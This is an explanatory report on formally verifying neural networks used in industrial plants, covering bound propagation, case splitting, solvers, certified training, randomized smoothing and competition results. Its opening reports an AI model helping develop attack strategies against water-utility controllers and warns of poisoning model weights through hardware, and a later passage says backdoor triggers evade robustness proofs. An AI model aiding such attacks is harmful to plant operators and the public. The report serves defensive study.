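On 19 August, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and four partner agencies warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that intruders were using AI-generated programs against Siemens controllers. AI greatly reduced the skill and time the intruders needed, but they were not attacking AI systems. They looked for controllers with outdated software, poor passwords or a direct connection to the internet, all of which are well-known weaknesses. Their programs could also read the controllers' ladder logic, and the agencies believed the intruders were using such access to learn about plants before disrupting them. Making a controller's logic readable to engineers can therefore help intruders too.

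Other reports concern possible attacks. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes how AI helps people who attack utilities. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports tests in which Anthropic's model Claude helped develop strategies against controllers of the type that water utilities use. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports a warning that attackers could change a model's weights by compromising the hardware it depends on. That would be an attack on a model, but the article describes no actual incident.

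There may be few known cases because attackers rarely bother with neural networks while so many controllers are exposed to the internet, or because companies keep such attacks private or never recognise them. Opacity makes it more likely that attacks go unrecognised, because operators who mistook manipulated readings for drift would retrain the model and have no attack to report.

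## How a property of a neural network is proved

Engineers can already prove properties of the ordinary programs that run plant equipment. A programmable logic controller repeats a cycle, typically every 1 to 100 milliseconds. It copies the sensor readings into memory, runs its program on that copy, and sends the results to the valves and motors. The copy stays the same while the program runs, so verification software can treat the controller as a loop that receives one new set of readings per cycle.

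*ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes a verifier of this kind for ladder logic and other controller languages. The verifier allows any readings to arrive in any cycle and tries to prove that a stated property always holds. Some tools can prove this only for a fixed number of cycles, which is not enough for a controller that runs for years. ESBMC-PLC+ uses a method called k-induction. For example, to prove that a tank's inlet and drain valves are never open together, it first proves that this holds for the first k cycles after start-up. It then proves that whenever the property has held for k cycles in a row, it also holds in the next one. Applying this second result repeatedly extends the proof to every later cycle.

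*Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers at the physics laboratory CERN fully verified a program that protects people from radiation. The program keeps staff out of dangerous areas at GSI, a German accelerator centre, and has too many possible configurations to test them all. It also uses functions whose code Siemens hides, so the team ran these functions in a simulator and wrote open code that behaved the same way, which took about 100 lines for one function.

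Across CERN's projects, incomplete requirements were the most common discrepancy, rather than programming errors. For example, one requirement might switch an output on when a first signal arrives and another switch it off when a second arrives, without either specifying the output when both arrive together. Writing requirements precisely enough to prove them exposes such gaps. The safety standard IEC 61508 recommends formal methods for software depending on how critical it is, and Ontario's Darlington nuclear station has used them on its controllers, according to *SoK: Attacks on Industrial Control Logic and Formal Verification-Based Defenses* (Sun, Mera and colleagues, 2020).

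### What changes for a network

A neural network is less opaque than those Siemens functions, because anyone who has the file can read every weight and operation. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) points out that a network follows a precise sequence of instructions, as a program does, so formal verification is possible in principle.

One difficulty is the number of cases. The 9-metre tank rule has only two, depth above 9 metres or not, but the 100-neuron tank network has up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns. Another is that there is no specification to prove. Bollig observes that it is extremely hard to write down exactly when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need a network. It is also hard for a factory to define "cracked" exactly. Engineers therefore have to choose narrower properties that they can state exactly.

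### Stating the property

A verification query consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The question is whether

for all x in X, f(x) is in Y.

The property is false if any input in X gives an output outside Y, and such an input is called a counterexample. Engineers usually define X by setting a minimum and maximum for each input variable, and Y by one or more inequalities. The table gives three kinds of property.

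| Property | Inputs covered | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Range | All readings within a heater's normal limits | The network never asks for more than 80% of full power |
| Monotonicity | Any two sets of tank readings that differ only in pump current | The set with the higher current never gives a weaker signal to shut the valve |
| Local robustness | Every image that differs from one photograph of a cracked lighter by at most 2% of the brightness range in each pixel | The label stays "defective" |

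The monotonicity property would have exposed the worst of the four valve rules that fitted the tank's records, the one in which a higher current keeps the valve open. An engineer can state this property without knowing anything about the network's weights. It is harder to check than a range property because it compares two outputs of the same network. The verifier needs two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used two copies to prove robustness for all inputs at once, but succeeded only on small networks. The standard language for writing queries could not express such comparisons until its second version, released in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

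Most research concerns local robustness. Its formal definition, for a photograph x and a limit ε, is

for all x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε then f(x′) = f(x),

where ‖x − x′‖ measures the size of the change, for example as the largest change to any pixel. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, attribute its popularity to the fact that it remains well defined for images and text, where a fuller specification is often impractical. Nobody has to define a crack, because the network's own label for the photograph serves as the reference. The price is that each proof covers only the surroundings of one photograph.

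### Bounding the output

A network with two neurons is enough to show how a proof works. Suppose it sets the heating of a distillation tower from two readings, x₁ and x₂, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ + h₂

The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.2.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which works out the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity from the limits of the quantities before it:

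- x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1.
- x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
- y = h₁ + h₂ therefore lies between 0 and 2.

The upper limit of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the property. The first neuron reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0, and the second only when x₂ is 1, so they can't both reach 1 for the same input. Interval arithmetic misses this because it keeps only each neuron's limits and discards how both neurons depend on x₂.

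Linear bounds keep the connection. Write z for a neuron's weighted total. If z lies between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) starts at 0, stays flat until z = 0, then rises to 1. A straight line from the start of this graph to its end lies on or above it everywhere, so

ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2.

Both neurons have totals between −1 and 1. Substituting those totals gives

h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2

h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ − 1 + 1)/2 = (x₁ + x₂)/2

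and adding the two gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1 + x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + 0.5 ≤ 1.5.

The two x₂ terms cancel, which reduces the limit from 2 to 1.5. The remaining slack comes from the straight line, which is 0.5 too high at z = 0.

In a larger network, the verifier repeats this layer by layer, which is called bound propagation. If a later neuron subtracts h₁ instead of adding it, the verifier also needs a lower bound on h₁, such as h₁ ≥ 0 or h₁ ≥ x₁ − x₂. *Position* (2025), a paper on how much robustness proofs contribute to security, describes interval bounds as more general and linear bounds as typically tighter. Both tend to become looser as the network gets deeper, because each layer starts from bounds that are already too wide.

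### Splitting into cases

The verifier can find the exact maximum by considering each on-off pattern separately. Within a pattern, y is a weighted sum, so a computer can quickly find its largest value on the inputs that produce that pattern.

| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs covered | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
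| On | Off | x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| Off | On | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| Off | Off | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 |

These four cases cover every possible input, so y never exceeds 1 and the property is true. The network reaches the maximum at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, among other inputs.

Going through every pattern would be hopeless in a large network. Branch and bound avoids most of them by computing cheap bounds first and splitting only where they fail. For the limit of 1.2, it goes as follows:

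1. The linear bound for all inputs is 1.5, which is too high, so the verifier splits on whether the first neuron is on.
2. If the first neuron is off, h₁ = 0 and y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 ≤ 1. This is below 1.2, so the verifier need not split on the second neuron here.
3. If the first neuron is on, h₁ = x₁ − x₂ exactly, and y ≤ (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = (3x₁ − x₂)/2 ≤ 1.5. This is still too high, so the verifier splits on the second neuron.
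4. With both neurons on, y = 2x₁ − 1 ≤ 1. With only the first on, y = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1. Both are below 1.2, which completes the proof.

The verifier examined three final cases instead of four. In a network with 300 neurons, if a bound settles a case after 20 splits, the verifier can skip up to 2²⁸⁰ patterns of the other neurons.

A smaller set of inputs also makes the proof easier. Suppose x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.1. Then x₁ − x₂ is between 0.7 and 1, so the first neuron is always on, and x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at most 0.1. Interval arithmetic now gives y ≤ 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 without splitting. This helps with local robustness queries, which allow only small changes around one input. For one test point on an aircraft network, Katz and colleagues found that a robustness proof took 6 seconds when each scaled input could change by up to 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025 and about four hours at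 0.1.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, combines branch and bound with linear bounds. Ladner and colleagues reproduce its developers' description. The program adjusts the bounds automatically to make them tighter and computes them on graphics processors. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that remove impossible combinations left in by the bounds.

### Constraint solvers

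The engineers can also give the whole problem to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of equations and inequalities. They have it search for an input within the allowed limits that makes y greater than 1.2, which would violate the property. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the property holds.

The network's weighted sums are already linear equations, which solvers handle well. Each ReLU is an either-or condition: either z ≤ 0 and h = 0, or z > 0 and h = z. One way to express this is to add a variable θ that must be 0 or 1. Khedher, Awadid and colleagues (2024), in *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*, describe the method, which is called big-M. For a neuron whose total never goes outside −M to M, a compact version is

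h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z + M(1 − θ), h ≤ Mθ.

When θ is 1, these inequalities force h to equal z. When θ is 0, they force h to be 0 and z to be at most 0. Solvers for such mixed-integer problems often begin by letting θ take any value between 0 and 1. With M = 1, the last two inequalities become h ≤ z + 1 − θ and h ≤ θ. Adding them gives 2h ≤ z + 1, which is the linear bound from the worked example. Constraint solving and bound propagation therefore have much in common, although they organise the calculation differently.

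A solver that tries both halves of every either-or condition may have to solve up to 2ⁿ subproblems for n neurons. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, postpones these choices. It treats a neuron's total and its output as separate variables and allows their values to be inconsistent at first. It then corrects the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only after five corrections to that neuron. Meanwhile, it keeps tightening the limits on every variable, which often shows that a neuron can only be on or can only be off. The team often found that after Reluplex had split about 10% of the neurons, the limits determined whether each of the others was on or off.

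### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. The table shows what each method can conclude about the example network for three limits on y.

| Method | Upper limit found | Is y ≤ 1.6? | Is y ≤ 1.2? | Is y ≤ 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
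| Linear bounds | 1.5 | Proved | Unknown | Unknown |
| Splitting into all cases | 1 | Proved | Proved | False, since x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 give y = 1 |

All three methods are sound, but only splitting into cases is complete. With the other two, an engineer who gets "unknown" cannot tell whether the property is false or the bounds are too loose to prove it. Searching for adversarial examples can only disprove a property. It might quickly find the input that breaks the limit of 0.9, but it could not prove that the limit of 1.2 holds.

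Theoretical soundness also assumes exact arithmetic. Reluplex rounds its numbers, as most scientific software does, because computing with exact fractions is usually at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues added checks on the accumulated rounding error but say that the checks do not guarantee soundness.

### What NP-completeness means for a plant

Katz and colleagues showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete when the conditions on inputs and outputs are linear. The problem is to decide whether any input satisfies a given list of such conditions, for example that y is at least 1.2. Running the network is a quick way to check a proposed input, but finding one that satisfies them all, or showing that none exists, may take far longer.

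The proof turns a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle gives a list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and equals 0 if all three are 0. A network can compute this for every condition and add up the results, using 1 − c for "not C". It can output the number of conditions only if the puzzle has a solution. (Extra neurons keep the inputs very close to 0 or 1.) A fast verifier for all networks would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly, along with thousands of other problems that computer scientists have reduced to 3-SAT. Most of them believe that no fast method exists.

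The ReLUs cause the difficulty. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) explains that without them, each query is an ordinary linear problem that computers solve quickly. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a single layer with ReLUs is enough for NP-hardness. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also fills a gap in an earlier argument by bounding the length of the numbers needed in a solution.

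NP-completeness describes the worst case as networks grow. It rules out a verifier that is fast on every network, unless 3-SAT has a fast algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt. It does not show that any particular network is hard to verify. Katz and colleagues tested 45 networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 5 inputs and 300 neurons. In theory, 300 neurons allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off patterns and splits up to 300 deep, but for each property Reluplex settled, the maximum depth, averaged over the networks tested, was 69 or less. It proved one property of 42 networks in less than eight hours in total, while another property, of a single network, took 50 hours.

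In 2025, Alberti and colleagues ran newer verifiers on the same properties. One called nnenum proved the 50-hour property in 7 seconds. The computers were different, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a speed-up of more than 25,000 times. Reluplex had also run out of time on the property that the network never advises a sharp turn when the aircraft are far apart in height, and nnenum found a counterexample in about two minutes. Another modern verifier ran out of time after four minutes on a property that nnenum proved in 4 seconds, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that a property is too hard to verify.

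The number of inputs matters a great deal. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, studied the simple method of examining every region in which a network follows one formula. Its running time grows roughly as

n^((ℓ − 1)d),

where n is the number of neurons in each hidden layer, ℓ is the number of layers including the output, and d is the number of inputs. They proved that, under a standard assumption, no method can do much better on all networks. For the tank network, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons and four inputs, the formula gives 50⁸, or about 4 × 10¹³. The earlier estimate of about 4 million regions is more realistic, and at a millisecond each, a computer would need roughly an hour. For a camera, where every pixel is an input, examining every region is out of the question.

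*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the problem remains NP-complete even for networks with a single input and only four neurons per layer, if they can have any number of layers. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves, again under a standard assumption, that small random changes to every weight do not make all networks easy to verify, so the hard cases do not depend on unlucky coincidences among the weights. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

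A plant's engineers therefore have to try a verifier, with a time limit, to find out whether it can handle their network. Khedher and colleagues advise industrial users to start with formal verification, test the model with adversarial attacks if a proof is infeasible, and retrain it if the attacks succeed.

### Training a network that is easier to verify

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), adversarial training produces networks that resist many attacks but are difficult to verify. Certified training instead computes an upper limit, often with interval arithmetic, on the error that any allowed change to the input could cause, and adjusts the weights to lower that limit.

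For an inspection network, the limit applies to the gap between the score for the correct label and the score for each other label. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines interval bound propagation as a way to find a guaranteed minimum for these gaps. If every minimum is above zero for all allowed changes to a photograph, none of those changes can alter the label. Training that widens these guaranteed gaps produces a network that even a simple verifier can verify.

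The two-neuron example suggests why accuracy suffers. Interval arithmetic gives its output an upper limit of 2, although the true maximum is 1. A network with one neuron, y = ReLU(x₁), also has a maximum of 1, and interval arithmetic finds it exactly. But this network does not use x₂, so it does worse if the right amount of heating depends on both readings. Training for tight bounds can similarly make a network less likely to combine inputs in ways the task requires.

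*Improving Certified Robustness* reports that pushing too hard for tight bounds worsens the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and the share of test inputs with a proof. The best current methods therefore mix certified training with adversarial training. On a line that makes 10,000 lighters a day, a drop in accuracy from 99% to 96% would raise wrong decisions from 100 to 400 a day, even without an attack. That may be acceptable if a worker checks every rejected lighter, but less so if the network is the last check before shipping.

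### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a weaker guarantee for networks that are too large to verify exactly. A plant that uses it makes many copies of a photograph, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and uses the most common label. A small change to the original photograph only slightly alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can overturn only a narrow majority.

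For noise that follows the usual bell curve with standard deviation σ in each pixel, the result of the vote stays the same for every change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here p is the share of all possible noisy copies that receive the winning label, and it must be above one half. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations, so 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

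Nobody can try all possible noisy copies, so the plant must estimate p from a sample, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. Suppose σ is 0.25, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, and every copy in the sample gets the same label. At 99.9% confidence, the plant can claim a radius R of only 0.38 with 100 copies, 0.62 with 1,000 and 0.80 with 10,000. In a photograph of 10,000 pixels, a radius of 0.62 covers a change of up to 0.62 to one pixel, but only about 0.006 to every pixel at once.

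*LipNeXt* (2026) puts the usual rate of false guarantees below 0.1% and argues that even this is too high where security is critical. Functional-safety engineers already work with failure probabilities, so a small, known chance of error need not rule the method out for a plant. Computing time may be a bigger obstacle. *LipNeXt* reports that each image needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network. If a run takes 5 milliseconds, 10,000 consecutive runs take 50 seconds, which is far too long for a production line. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with calculation and makes certification nearly ten times faster.

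Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because the network has to recognise noisy photographs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* compares earlier methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. It measures a change as the sum of the changes to all pixels. The best method gave correct and guaranteed labels to 69.8% of the photographs for changes of up to 0.5, and to 29.2% for changes of up to 3. When the network had not trained on noisy photographs, the share at 0.5 was about 10%, no better than guessing.

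The guarantee often understates a network's robustness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested a smoothed detector of malicious network traffic with attacks prepared on a substitute model. In every test, the detector withstood a larger share of the attacks than was guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of that gap arises because the tests counted only traffic that the detector had classified correctly before the attack, whereas the guaranteed figure also counts errors made without an attack as failures.

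A plant can use randomized smoothing even if its supplier withholds the weights, because the method needs only the network's outputs. However, the guarantee applies to the vote, so the plant has to use the vote in service instead of a single run of the original network. The guarantee also covers only small changes to one input. It could support a claim that slight changes to a photograph will not hide a crack, but not a claim that the tank valve shuts at every depth above 9.1 metres.

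## What proofs about industrial networks cover and what they miss

Unlike randomized smoothing, an exact proof can cover every reading in a range, but only if the verifier finishes in time. The best public evidence on how often verifiers finish comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has run every year since 2020.

### The 2026 competition

Each test in the competition, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, and nothing if it runs out of time, crashes or returns "unknown". It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right. The organisers run all the verifiers on rented computers of equal cost. They group related instances into benchmarks and give each benchmark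 the same weight in the final score.

Ladner and colleagues list 13 verifiers for 2026, up from seven in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The regular track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks, each of which at least half the participants had voted for. The table shows the four verifiers that solved the most instances, and a simple one for comparison.

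| Verifier | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Share of instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% (3,164) |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% (3,108) |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% (2,679) |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% (2,637) |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% (1,551) |

Vibecheck came second in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and call it "vibe-coded", meaning that they left most of the programming to AI. It combines known techniques with a method of splitting into cases that they think may be new. The winner had years of published research behind it, but it beat Vibecheck by only 65 points out of a possible 2,400. Vibecheck also received no penalties for wrong answers. (Bak is a co-author of the competition's report.)

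SuperSimple is deliberately basic. It searches for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation once without splitting into cases. Its 46% roughly indicates what a plant's engineers could achieve without verification expertise.

Participants chose the benchmarks behind the winner's 94%, so that figure is not an estimate of a plant's chance of verifying its own network. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track. Many proposers also removed instances that were too easy, or set time limits to suit the competition. On one benchmark that its proposer made deliberately difficult, α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of 60 instances.

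### Benchmarks close to industry

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, supplied three convolutional networks that estimate a mechanical component's remaining useful life from in-flight sensor readings. Some of the properties to be proved concern robustness when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5–40%. Others require the estimate to move in the expected direction when readings shift by 5–20%, or to stay within an expected range when the readings are within given limits.

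In the power-flow benchmark, networks predict the best generator outputs for an electricity grid, because calculating them is slow. The outputs have to meet demand without overloading lines or pushing voltages out of range. The verifier has to show that, for every demand close to a known workable case, the prediction breaks the grid's limits by no more than a set tolerance.

The third benchmark concerns the stability of a controller for a simplified drone that moves in two dimensions. It uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of the drone a number, much like an energy. If the controller makes this number fall at every step, the drone must settle. Each instance covers the states whose number is within a randomly chosen range.

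| | Remaining useful life | Power flow | Controller stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Weights and biases in each | 60,000–262,000 | 4,000–680,000 | 275 |
| Inputs | 400–800 | 22–402 | 6 |
| Instances | 62 | 69 | 80 |
| Solved by α,β-CROWN | 45 proved, 17 false | 62 proved, 6 false | 68 proved, 12 false |
| Unsolved by α,β-CROWN | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unsolved by Vibecheck | 0 | 3 | 0 |
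| Unsolved by PyRAT | 0 | 29 | 72 |

The unsolved instances include timeouts, crashes and answers of "unknown", which the organisers do not count separately.

Seven verifiers solved every remaining-life instance. Networks of this size could plausibly do predictive maintenance in a factory, so size no longer seems to be the main obstacle to proving simple properties of them. The 17 false properties are also useful, because each one gives an engineer a specific set of readings on which the network violates the property. Some of these counterexamples may not matter, since a 40% change to 16 readings could be impossible in service. Someone who knows the equipment would have to decide which ones do.

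Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, in April 2023. The benchmark paper cites it for the view that assessing correctness and robustness is a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions. Proofs can only partly replace the links between requirements and code that developers of ordinary aircraft software rely on, because a proof rules out only behaviour that someone thought to forbid, and most of the Collins properties apply only near particular recorded inputs.

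The power-flow results also call for some caution, because the proposers picked demand ranges and tolerances for which a simple attack found no counterexample. The verifiers still found six false properties that the attack had missed. The proposers acknowledge that the changes in demand do not exactly follow physical laws. In the stability benchmark, a small neural network approximates the drone's equations of motion. The 68 proofs therefore apply to the approximation, and a real drone could behave differently.

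Networks that inspect photographs remain much harder to verify. The benchmark with 60 difficult instances came from a larger trial on six image networks, in which α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, after about 35 days of computing in total. This happened even though the photographs were tiny by factory standards and the developers had used certified training, which is meant to make networks easier to verify. The most accurate network labeled 85% of ordinary photographs correctly, but the verifier could guarantee the correct label for only 60%.

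### Following a plant over time

A controller can always keep its output within limits and still let a tank fill slowly until it overflows. A verifier has to analyse the closed loop to rule this out.

The verifier starts from a set of possible states, such as every depth between 4 and 6 metres. It computes a set that contains every output the network could give for those states, then a set, called an enclosure, that contains every state the plant could reach before the controller acts again. The next step starts from that enclosure. If no enclosure includes an unsafe state, the plant is safe for the whole period. But each enclosure is usually slightly larger than the set of states the plant can reach, and the excess carries into the next step.

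Suppose a controller moves the tank's depth halfway towards 5 metres every minute. It lowers the depth by

u = 0.5 × (depth − 5),

which is negative, and so raises the depth, when the tank is below 5 metres. The table compares the depths that the tank can really reach with an enclosure from interval arithmetic, which treats the depth and u as if they were unrelated.

| Minutes | Real depths | Enclosure |
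|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 6 m | 4 to 6 m |
| 1 | 4.5 to 5.5 m | 3.5 to 6.5 m |
| 2 | 4.75 to 5.25 m | 2.75 to 7.25 m |
| 3 | 4.875 to 5.125 m | 1.625 to 8.375 m |

In the first minute, u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so interval arithmetic gives a highest depth of 6 + 0.5 = 6.5 metres. But u is −0.5 only when the depth is 4 metres, so a tank at 6 metres cannot rise. If the tank overflows at 8 metres, then after three minutes the verifier can no longer rule out an overflow, although the real depth never exceeds 6 metres. After ten minutes, the computed range of depths is 115 metres wide, while the real range is 2 millimetres wide.

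A better verifier keeps track of how u depends on the depth, so it can simplify the new depth to 0.5 × depth + 2.5 and get the exact range. But most plants have nonlinear equations, so their computed ranges are still somewhat too wide. The verifier can also split the starting depths into ten pieces, each 0.2 metres wide, and follow each piece separately. After three minutes, each enclosure is only 0.675 metres wide. Splitting only delays the growth, however, and the number of pieces multiplies with every additional variable.

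*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in closed-loop verification, with four programs and 12 benchmarks. One benchmark is a drone with 12 state variables. Its controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and acts every 0.1 seconds. The drone's three position variables and three velocities each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and it has to settle at an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 metres within five seconds, or 50 control steps.

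| Program | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Proved | 33 seconds |
| CROWN-Reach | Proved, after splitting the starting set into 1,024 pieces | 58 minutes |
| JuliaReach | Proved only for starting values between −0.004 and 0.004 | 10 seconds |
| immrax | None reported | – |

JuliaReach's proof covers only a trillionth of the full starting set, because its starting range was 100 times narrower in each of six variables. Even the full set includes only starts in which the drone is perfectly level and not rotating, so the proofs do not cover a start with a tilt of one degree.

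Longer runs are harder to verify. In another benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a cart for ten seconds, acting every 0.02 seconds, for a total of 500 steps. CORA verified the controller only after each of the four starting ranges was cut to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the starting set. No program could verify, for the full starting set, that a spacecraft approaching another to dock would obey a speed limit for 40 seconds. CORA's enclosure grew uncontrollably, although simulated flights looked stable. Sasaki and colleagues blame the safety rule, in which the speed limit is a nonlinear function of the distance between the two spacecraft.

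Training can make a controller much easier to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller that steers a robot around an obstacle, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller.

The verdict can also depend on how engineers model the controller's timing. Three of the programs proved that a controller acting every 0.05 seconds brings a pendulum into a safe range. The fourth, immrax, can only represent a controller that acts continuously, and under that assumption the same network failed. A plant's engineers would need to know how its control hardware times its actions, including any delays.

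None of the controllers had more than about 1,000 neurons or 12 inputs, and the programs solved almost exactly the same instances as in 2025. The programs also had exact equations for each machine, which a refinery may not have. Imubit trained the controller for Big West's debutaniser tower on a neural network that imitates the tower. A verifier could use the imitation instead of equations, but the proof would then depend on how closely the imitation matches the tower, especially in the rare conditions that matter most for safety.

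A proof covering 50 steps is also of limited use for a tower that runs for months. Some properties avoid a time limit by requiring that every state in a region is safe and that a plant in the region is still there one step later. If both hold, a plant that starts in the region stays safe forever, by the same reasoning as k-induction for ladder logic. VNN-COMP had 12 such instances for small control tasks with two to six state variables. Three verifiers solved them all, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

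### Requirements without a formula

Every proof needs an exactly stated property, but much of what manufacturers want from a network has no exact definition. For example, nobody has a formula that covers all photographs of a scratch. A pattern that is a defect on polished steel may be normal grain on brushed steel, and inspectors sometimes disagree about how bad a mark must be to count as a defect.

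One way round this is to verify the network together with a second network that generates its inputs. Researchers did this for a controller that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. The second network generates the camera's view from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent other conditions, so the combined network has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The VNN-COMP organisers credited nine verifiers with solving all 60 instances based on the combined network.

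A factory could do the same with a network that draws scratches of any length, width and angle. The proof would cover every scratch this network can draw, but not a new kind of damage that appears when a tool wears out. Someone would still have to judge whether the drawn scratches look like real ones.

"Normal operation" is just as hard to define. An engineer might want a proof that an anomaly detector never raises an alarm on normal readings, and define normal by a minimum and maximum for each sensor. For the tank, those limits would include an inflow of 3 cubic metres a minute with a pump current of zero. That combination is a sign of a failed sensor and should raise an alarm, so a good detector would fail verification. Adding a rule that ties current to inflow removes this case, but start-up, cleaning and product changes need their own rules too, so engineers would end up writing much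 of the detector by hand.

Writing these rules may still expose gaps, as it did for CERN's ordinary control programs. An engineer who has to state what a network should do when the current sensor fails may discover that nobody has decided.

### Attacks outside the proved range

Robustness proofs usually cover very small changes. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether an indoor robot's object-recognition network keeps the same label when the camera moves or turns, for example by 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A camera mounted near an industrial press probably shakes by more than that with every stroke. The best verifiers proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties and found counterexamples to six.

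Many real attacks also fall outside the range of a typical proof. Suppose a factory has proved that its inspection network keeps the label "defective" when no pixel changes by more than 2% of the brightness range. The proof does not cover a sticker that turns 100 pixels from black to white, because those pixels change by 100%, even though they make up only 1% of a 10,000-pixel photograph. It also does not cover a visible mark that triggers a backdoor, so the network could be backdoored even if the factory had a proof for every photograph in its test set.

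Proofs over a whole range of readings are much stronger. If a verifier proves that the tank network shuts the valve at every depth from 9.1 to 12 metres, whatever the other three readings are, then no trigger within those ranges can keep the valve open, even one the engineers do not know about. Testing cannot give this assurance. Such a proof is realistic for a network with four inputs but not for one that processes camera images.

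Even this proof covers only the readings, not the actual water level, so an intruder who falsifies the depth gauge can still keep the valve open, just as they could under the written 9-metre rule.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat a network as a set of formulas with exact numbers, but the program that runs the network rounds after every step. With common 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits,

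(10,000,000 + 0.4) − 10,000,000 = 0,

because the first sum rounds back to 10,000,000. Subtracting the two large numbers first gives 0.4. Networks rarely contain numbers this large, but they perform millions of additions, and different processors may perform them in different orders. A network with a proved upper limit of 1.2 might therefore output 1.200001 in the plant.

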